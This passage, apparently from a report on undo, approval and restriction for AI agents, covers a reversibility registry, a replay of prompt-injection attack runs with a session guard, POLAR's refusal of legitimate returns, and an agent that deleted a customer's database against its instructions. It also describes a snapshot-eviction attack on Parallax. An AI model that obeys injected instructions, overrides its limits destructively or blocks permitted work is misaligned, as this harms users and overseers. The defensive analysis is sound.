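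A repeat also becomes less comparable with the original run over time. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may have seen those solutions in training. Epoch can leave the solved problems out of a comparison, but it can't restore them as unsolved test problems.

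### Samples that a robot uses up

A robot laboratory, where an agent chooses experiments and machines carry them out, can run out of materials that money can't replace. Suppose a freezer holds 400 microlitres of blood serum from each of 96 patients, taken before they started a treatment, and one test uses 50 microlitres. If the agent sets the wrong incubation temperature and the robot fills a plate with serum from all 96 patients, the laboratory wastes an eighth of its supply. Making the same mistake on eight plates overnight would use up all the serum.

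The laboratory could ask the patients for more blood, but they have now been treated, so it couldn't use the new samples to answer the original question. Using up the first samples is therefore more like deleting the only copy of a dataset than overspending on processors. Ordinary chemicals are more like processor time, because the laboratory can buy them again and loses only the money and the time it waits for delivery.

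Some materials allow a kind of backup. A laboratory can grow more cells from a frozen stock as long as the robot never uses the last tube, though cells change as they multiply. It can also copy DNA in large quantities, but the standard copying reaction doesn't preserve the chemical marks that cells attach to DNA, so the copies are useless for studying those marks. As with a software snapshot, the laboratory has to know in advance which properties the copy needs to keep.

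Staging works here much as it does for compute. The robot can first run the whole procedure with water, which shows whether it moves the right volumes to the right places. It can then use leftover serum from healthy donors, which would probably show that the temperature was wrong. It would open the patients' samples last, perhaps eight at a time. If the fault showed only in patient serum, eight patients would still lose 50 microlitres each. Thawing a tube to take a little from it can also damage the rest.

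Rolling back the agent's sandbox can make things worse if the inventory is stored there. The restored inventory would list 400 microlitres of serum for each patient when the tubes hold 350, and the agent would plan experiments with serum that has already been used. The laboratory should keep its record of used materials outside the snapshots and check it against the freezer, since a robot that crashed halfway through a plate may have used samples without recording them.

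### Experiments on people

People remember what happened to them, and an experiment can change their health. Suppose an agent recruits 500 people for an online study, pays them $3 each and shows all of them the wrong version of the questionnaire. The laboratory can delete the answers, but it has spent $1,500 and the participants have seen the questions. If the study depends on a first reaction, they can't take part again. The agent can recruit others if the topic is common, but if only 60 people with a rare disease are willing to take part, the same mistake could end the study.

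Starting with 20 participants would limit the first loss to $60 and those 20 participants. Doctors testing a new drug often start with only one or two volunteers and wait before treating anyone else. Waiting helps only if harm appears quickly. If harm takes a year to appear, everyone treated in the meantime will have been exposed to it, just as a fault that appears only in the final test wastes the whole training run.

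Looking at the results early can also weaken the experiment. If researchers test for a difference after each of five equal batches of participants, at the usual 5% threshold, and stop when they find one, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Clinical trials deal with this by fixing the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one. An agent that checks incoming data continuously would need the same rule, set before the first participant arrives.

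A participant can stop further exposure by withdrawing, but that doesn't remove a drug's effects or the memory of a distressing question. Researchers can explain a deception afterwards, pay for medical treatment or offer money. These remedies may be adequate for a confusing questionnaire, but they can only help someone live with a lasting injury.

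## Deciding which actions still need approval

Nobody can undo a file download or recover a used processor hour or blood sample. So a team that lets an agent take reversible actions freely has to identify the irreversible ones before the agent takes them. Michael Chen wants a list that rates the 50 to 100 most common agent actions by how long they stay reversible, who sees them in the meantime, what they trigger and what reversing them costs. Waghmare and Sufi have built a longer but coarser registry that sorts 536 tools into five Reversibility Classes.

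### Five classes, from R0 to R4

A class describes a call that works as requested, so it covers an agent that deletes the wrong folder but not a delete command that malfunctions.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Example from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Reading a training log |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing the training script on the agent's own Git branch |
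| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | Reserving processors that the team can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Changing who can open a shared dataset |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Uploading the trained model to a public page |

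A person can still authorise an R4 action, but the agent may not take it on its own.

The class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. A call that deletes last spring's logs is R1 if the agent's own account can restore a saved copy, R3 if only the storage administrator can, and R4 if no copy exists. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier starts from the worst effect a tool can have and lowers the class only if a written rule matches the arguments of the call. It gives R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise. A team can also lower a call to R1 by declaring that it will save the earlier state first. If the save fails, the original class applies again. Such a declaration can't lower the class of a disclosure.

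The rules that lower a class are easy to get wrong. A database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads, but it can also call a function that changes data, so the first word alone doesn't justify R0. The tool's name may not be enough to determine the class either. The registry has a single rating, R3, for closing a browser tab, but the effect can depend on the browser. In Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

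Reversibility is also different from severity. A $2 million payment to the wrong supplier may be R2 if the supplier will return the money, but the laboratory could miss payroll in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want teams to use the classes alongside spending limits and permissions.

Zhai and colleagues use only four classes: idempotent (which they use to mean that the action changes nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They have no equivalent of R3, so PocketOS's deleted database, which the hosting company could restore but the customer could not, is hard to classify. R3 fits what happened, but before the deletion R4 would have been the prudent rating, because nobody had promised the customer that the hosting company would recover anything.

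### The registry and the tools' own labels

The tools in the registry come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to agents. Waghmare and Sufi rated 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. The R4 tools, which are irreversible, make up 21.5% of the registry and more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These ratings are drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi prepared and audited with AI assistance.

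A team could skip the registry and rely on the hints that tool makers attach to their tools. The hints indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, and whether it reaches outside systems. The MCP specification warns against trusting them unless the team trusts whoever wrote them. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other tool that reaches outside systems becomes R4. Among the rest, a tool that can destroy data becomes R3 and one that can't becomes R1. No combination of hints gives R2, so a tool maker can't use them to mark an action as compensable.

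Waghmare and Sufi could compare the two sets of labels for 481 of the tools, and the labels differed for 118. The hints were stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. The default gate asks for approval at R2 and above, so these differences would change its decision for 61 tools. With the hints, the gate would ask for approval for 41 tools that the registry rates below R2, and would not ask for 20 that the registry rates R2 or above. Fourteen of those 20 are R4 in the registry, including ten that their makers mark as read-only. Nobody has established which labels are right, so the 118 differences aren't necessarily errors by the tool makers.

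### Why the review doesn't validate the registry

Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, then reviewed 150 tools chosen from all five classes. Two lacked enough evidence to rate. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry:

| Registry class | Tools reviewed | Same class | Less recoverable | More recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 (2 left unrated) | 5 | 11 | 0 |
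| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The review was not independent. Besides being an author, Sufi saw an AI system's suggestions before deciding and approved 139 of the ratings in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI system rated a browser search tool R0 and missed its option to write the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi planned an experiment in which three people would rate the tools, but it didn't take place. They therefore report no measure of agreement between raters and don't treat the 75 matches as an estimate of accuracy.

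The 51% match rate also depends on the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool even though those classes are rare. If each class counted in proportion to its size in the registry, the match rate would be about 74%.

The R1 row is still worrying because R1 lets an agent change something without asking, and Sufi kept that rating for only one of the 31 tools. Across the review, ratings differed partly over whether an outsider might see the change and whether the agent itself could do the restoring. Both depend on the installation, so a team should test its own restore procedure for each R1 tool before letting the agent use it unsupervised. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so this testing is still needed.

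### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

To see when a gate based on the classes would ask for approval, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The runs came from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the data it reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. Hostile instructions appeared in 949 of the runs, and the other 1,209 were harmless. Without rerunning the agent, they checked each recorded call against several policies and counted the calls that each policy would have paused for approval.

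Their own gate, the session guard, tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once it has, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. For example, if an agent has read the team's Slack messages, the guard treats its next web request to an unlisted site as R4. A rule that blocks every write and allows every read would let that request through.

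| Policy | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, saving files first where possible | 29 | 1,903 |

The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, but the perfect score covers only the 29 in which Waghmare and Sufi could trace it to a particular action. The guard's advantage over the read/write rule comes entirely from 11 attacks in simulated Slack workspaces, and depends on treating a web visit as a possible leak. If the guard treats web visits as ordinary reading, it stops 18 attacks, the same number as the read/write rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence for watching outgoing requests after an agent has read private data, but weak evidence for the five classes themselves.

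### Whether undo reduces interruptions

Undo is attractive mainly because a team can stop asking for approval of anything it can restore. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a file's contents before the agent appended to it, which avoided only one of 1,904 approval requests in the replay. The recordings contained only 59 appends, of which 15 met the conditions for a private, restorable change, and 14 of those were in the attacked runs. Even without saved files, the session guard already required nine more requests in total than the simple rule.

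Under the session guard, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request for approval. Saving files first raised the number to 120.

The result reflects the benchmarks more than undo itself. Of the 1,904 approval requests, 1,819 came from simulated airlines, shops and phone companies, where the agent changes bookings and customer accounts. Waghmare and Sufi didn't simulate saving and restoring those records. A research agent that mostly edits files in a sandbox would gain much more, because a snapshot can cover nearly every change it makes. It would still need approval to book equipment, write to collaborators or order supplies.

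An approved budget might help more than snapshots with such work. R2 allows an agent to spend within a limit without asking each time, but the replay included no such limit. A team that approved $200 a week for cancellable bookings could avoid many approval requests while keeping the possible loss small.

### POLAR: finding the way back before acting

Under the five classes, a person decides on the doubtful calls. Kang and colleagues' POLAR makes the decision itself, by refusing any call that it can't find a good enough way to reverse. In the table of reverse calls that a person prepares for it, a tool that uses something up or has an effect outside the system scores zero. An entry that only compensates for an action, at a loss, scores

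$$\varphi = w\,(1 - \ell),$$

where $w$ is the person's confidence in the entry and $\ell$ rates the loss from 0 to 1. Suppose the person is 95% confident that cancelling a microscope booking makes up for it, and rates the fee as a loss of 0.1. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the agent may book. With a loss of 0.2 the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would refuse.

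POLAR raised task scores in fewer than half of its tests, and it's doubtful that the search for an inverse produced even those gains. The airline booking records contained no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact inverses, it refused almost every change. With one small model, this version raised the score by 0.087, while the full system raised it by 0.080 in a separate comparison. The margins of error overlap, and the simplest explanation is that refusing nearly everything helps a weak agent that makes many wrong bookings.

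Refusing actions hurt performance on the shop tasks. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 0.455 without POLAR and 0.213 with it. POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to process a return and 103 to process an exchange, because returns and exchanges have effects outside the shop's records. Customers may well have asked for those returns. Under the same rule, a laboratory's agent could never publish a finished dataset, even after everyone had agreed to its release.

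Asking the user to confirm would suit such requests better. Kang and colleagues built a confirmation gate but did not report its results because their archived records conflicted.

### Irreversible tools and irreversible actions

The share of tools rated R4 is a poor guide to how often an agent needs approval, because the agent may never use its irreversible tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' use of its models. Claude, Anthropic's model, judged that only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

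The two figures are compatible because the registry counts each tool once, while an agent might read files 300 times in a session and never delete a repository. Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference. They define a task's reversibility ratio, $\rho$, as the share of its tools that change nothing or that an agent can undo exactly, and conclude that a run of $n$ steps will include at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions that change something and can't be undone exactly. For the registry, $\rho$ is 0.68, so a run of 100 steps would contain at least 32 such actions. This conclusion follows only if the agent calls all its tools equally often.

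Waghmare and Sufi rated the worst effect a tool could have, whereas Claude judged a particular call in its context.

The right figure for a laboratory depends on what its agents do. In the replay, the session guard would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 harmless calls, or 22%, although these included R2 and R3 actions as well as irreversible ones. If an agent makes 500 calls a day, that rate would produce about 109 requests, which would take a reviewer 54 minutes at 30 seconds each. Anthropic's 0.8% would produce four requests, which would take two minutes. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, so its figure probably suits an agent that mostly writes code, while an agent that handles bookings and accounts may be closer to the replay.

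Anthropic's 0.8% figure has limits too. Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and long sessions of repeated file edits carry extra weight because the sample counts individual calls. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way, though Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. An agent without permission to send email can't send any, so the figure may be low partly because of such restrictions, and it isn't good evidence that they are unnecessary.

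### An illustrative cost comparison

Undo costs almost nothing until something goes wrong, while approval takes someone's time at every action. A simple model can compare them. The expected cost per action is

$$\text{undo: } s + q\,\big(dR + (1-d)L\big) \qquad \text{approval: } c + q\,(1-k)\,L$$

The values below are invented for illustration:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Probability that an action is a harmful mistake | 0.001 |
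| $L$ | Loss if the mistake stands | $10,000 |
| $s$ | Cost of saving the earlier state | $0.01 |
| $R$ | Cost of restoring it after a mistake | $50 |
| $d$ | Share of mistakes that someone notices in time to undo them | varies |
| $c$ | Cost of one approval, or 30 seconds of a reviewer at $60 an hour | $0.50 |
| $k$ | Share of mistakes that the reviewer catches | 0.7 |

With no protection, each action costs $qL$ = $10 on average. With approval, the average is $0.50 + $3.00 = $3.50. With undo, it is $10.01 − $9.95$d$, so undo is cheaper than approval when $d$ exceeds 6.51/9.95, or about 0.65.

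A team can also use both, so that undo catches some of the mistakes the reviewer misses:

| Share noticed in time, $d$ | Undo alone | Approval alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $0.56 | $3.50 | $0.67 |
| 0.65 | $3.54 | $3.50 | $1.57 |
| 0.10 | $9.02 | $3.50 | $3.21 |

With these numbers, using both beats undo alone until $d$ reaches about 0.93. The last column is probably too optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss subtle mistakes, and the calculation treats those as no harder to notice later than any others.

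The threshold depends heavily on how often harmful mistakes happen and how much they cost. If only one action in 10,000 is a harmful mistake, undo becomes cheaper than approval once $d$ exceeds about 0.21. If a mistake costs $500 at most, undo is cheaper at any $d$. For an irreversible action, $d$ is zero, so the cent spent on a snapshot is wasted.

### Mistakes that nobody notices in time

A mistake counts towards $d$ only if someone finds it before the saved state expires and before other people rely on the result. People notice a crashed script or a missing table within minutes or hours, so $d$ is close to 1, but a subtly wrong research result can go unnoticed for months.

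Suppose an agent cleans a table of measurements and fills the blank cells with zeros. One instrument was switched off for two days, so its average falls by 3%. No program fails, and the plot looks reasonable. The team publishes the result and spends six weeks on a follow-up experiment. Eight months later, another laboratory can't reproduce the finding. If the team still has the raw measurements, it can correct the table in seconds, but it can't recover the six weeks or the time other people spent on the published number. For this kind of mistake, $d$ might be 0.1.

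According to Anthropic, people trust coding agents sooner than other agents because engineers can run, test and review software before release. It expects people to move more slowly from approving actions to monitoring them in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, as is the case for many research results.

Approval doesn't solve the problem either, because a request to clean a table looks routine. If $k$ and $d$ are both 0.1, undo costs $9.02 per action and approval $9.50, only slightly less than the $10 cost with no protection. Money would be better spent on noticing mistakes sooner, since a check that raised $d$ from 0.1 to 0.6 would save nearly $5 per action. For instance, the team could add invented rows with a known correct average and check whether the agent's cleaning preserves it. The rows would need some blank cells, or the check would miss this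 fault.

### The case for restriction first

Restricting what an agent can do works even if nobody notices its mistakes. For example, an agent that never had a password can't leak it. This matters most for secrets and personal data.

Restricting the agent also works well for preventing data leaks, because so many harmless-looking calls can carry data out. The session guard could stop all 29 attacks only by requiring approval for ordinary web visits. Waghmare and Sufi gave it an empty list of approved destinations, so once the agent had read anything, every visit required approval. A laboratory that limits the network to a few documentation sites and package mirrors removes most of those requests and most of the routes for a leak. The agent can then read private data and work on it without approval for each step.

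Deliberate misuse strengthens the case further, because the cost model treats $d$ as a fixed share of accidental mistakes. An attacker who controls an agent through hidden instructions can choose an action that nobody will notice or be able to reverse. They can delete the snapshots first, if the agent's account allows it, or wait until the retention window has closed. In the AgentDojo recordings, attackers achieved their goal in 47 of 949 runs (5%), which is often enough to plan for. A newer model might resist more attacks, but attackers improve too.

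The drawback of restrictions is lost work. POLAR's refusals cut the scores of the stronger agents, and a researcher whose agent can't install a package has to install it by hand. A restriction also has to be enforced outside the agent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had instructions not to run destructive commands, but it had access to a token that allowed them.

### The case for undo first

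People who write restrictions have to predict which actions will do harm. Most of the deletions in the incidents came from ordinary commands that the agent needed for its work but ran on the wrong folder or database. Permissions can't prevent this mistake if the agent legitimately works in both the right folder and the wrong one. A snapshot can restore the deleted data even if nobody foresaw the mistake.

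Undo also lets people give agents more useful work. Michael Chen estimates that an agent with full access to someone's email and calendar could save them an hour a day, but most people grant only read access or none, because the harm from a single bad email could outweigh the time saved. People could give wider access to an agent that drafts every message for later review.

People seem to require fewer approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its users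 may have been changing an inconvenient default setting or taking on harder tasks. The pattern still favours undo, since people usually interrupt an agent after it has started to go wrong and then have to repair what it has done.

Chen suggests requiring approval for nearly everything a new agent does, then relaxing the rules as it earns trust. That works well for actions the team can undo, where a wrong judgement does little harm. It is risky for irreversible ones, because a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An agent that makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 actions has a 61% chance of getting through its first 500 without any. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 actions without a mistake. For an action such as publishing a dataset, few laboratories would reach that number.

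### Parallax: undo behind prevention

Fokou (2026) argues in *PARALLAX* that undo should come last, after prevention and detection. Fokou assumes that an attacker may take over the agent at any moment, so the model that reasons can't execute anything. A separate program checks each action the model proposes against fixed rules and, where needed, automated classifiers, another language model or a person. The program also labels sensitive data and blocks attempts to send it out. Just before a destructive action that has passed these checks, it saves the current state so that the user can reverse the action if the checks missed a problem.

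Parallax and an undo-first policy differ mainly over ordinary local actions. If a check in Parallax crashes or a person doesn't answer within five minutes, the action doesn't run. Fokou accepts that this will sometimes block legitimate work because the alternative is to let a harmful action through. Under an undo-first policy, someone who trusts their snapshots would let a local file edit run and check it later. The two approaches largely agree on actions that reach outside services, since Fokou also wants human approval for anything irreversible there.

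The agent can't directly delete Fokou's saved copies because they are stored outside its reach. But by default, the system keeps at most 100 copies, for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest copy whenever it reaches the limit, an attacker could damage a file, overwrite 100 unimportant ones and push out the copy the team needs. Limiting total storage for each file and setting a minimum age before any copy can expire would make that much harder.
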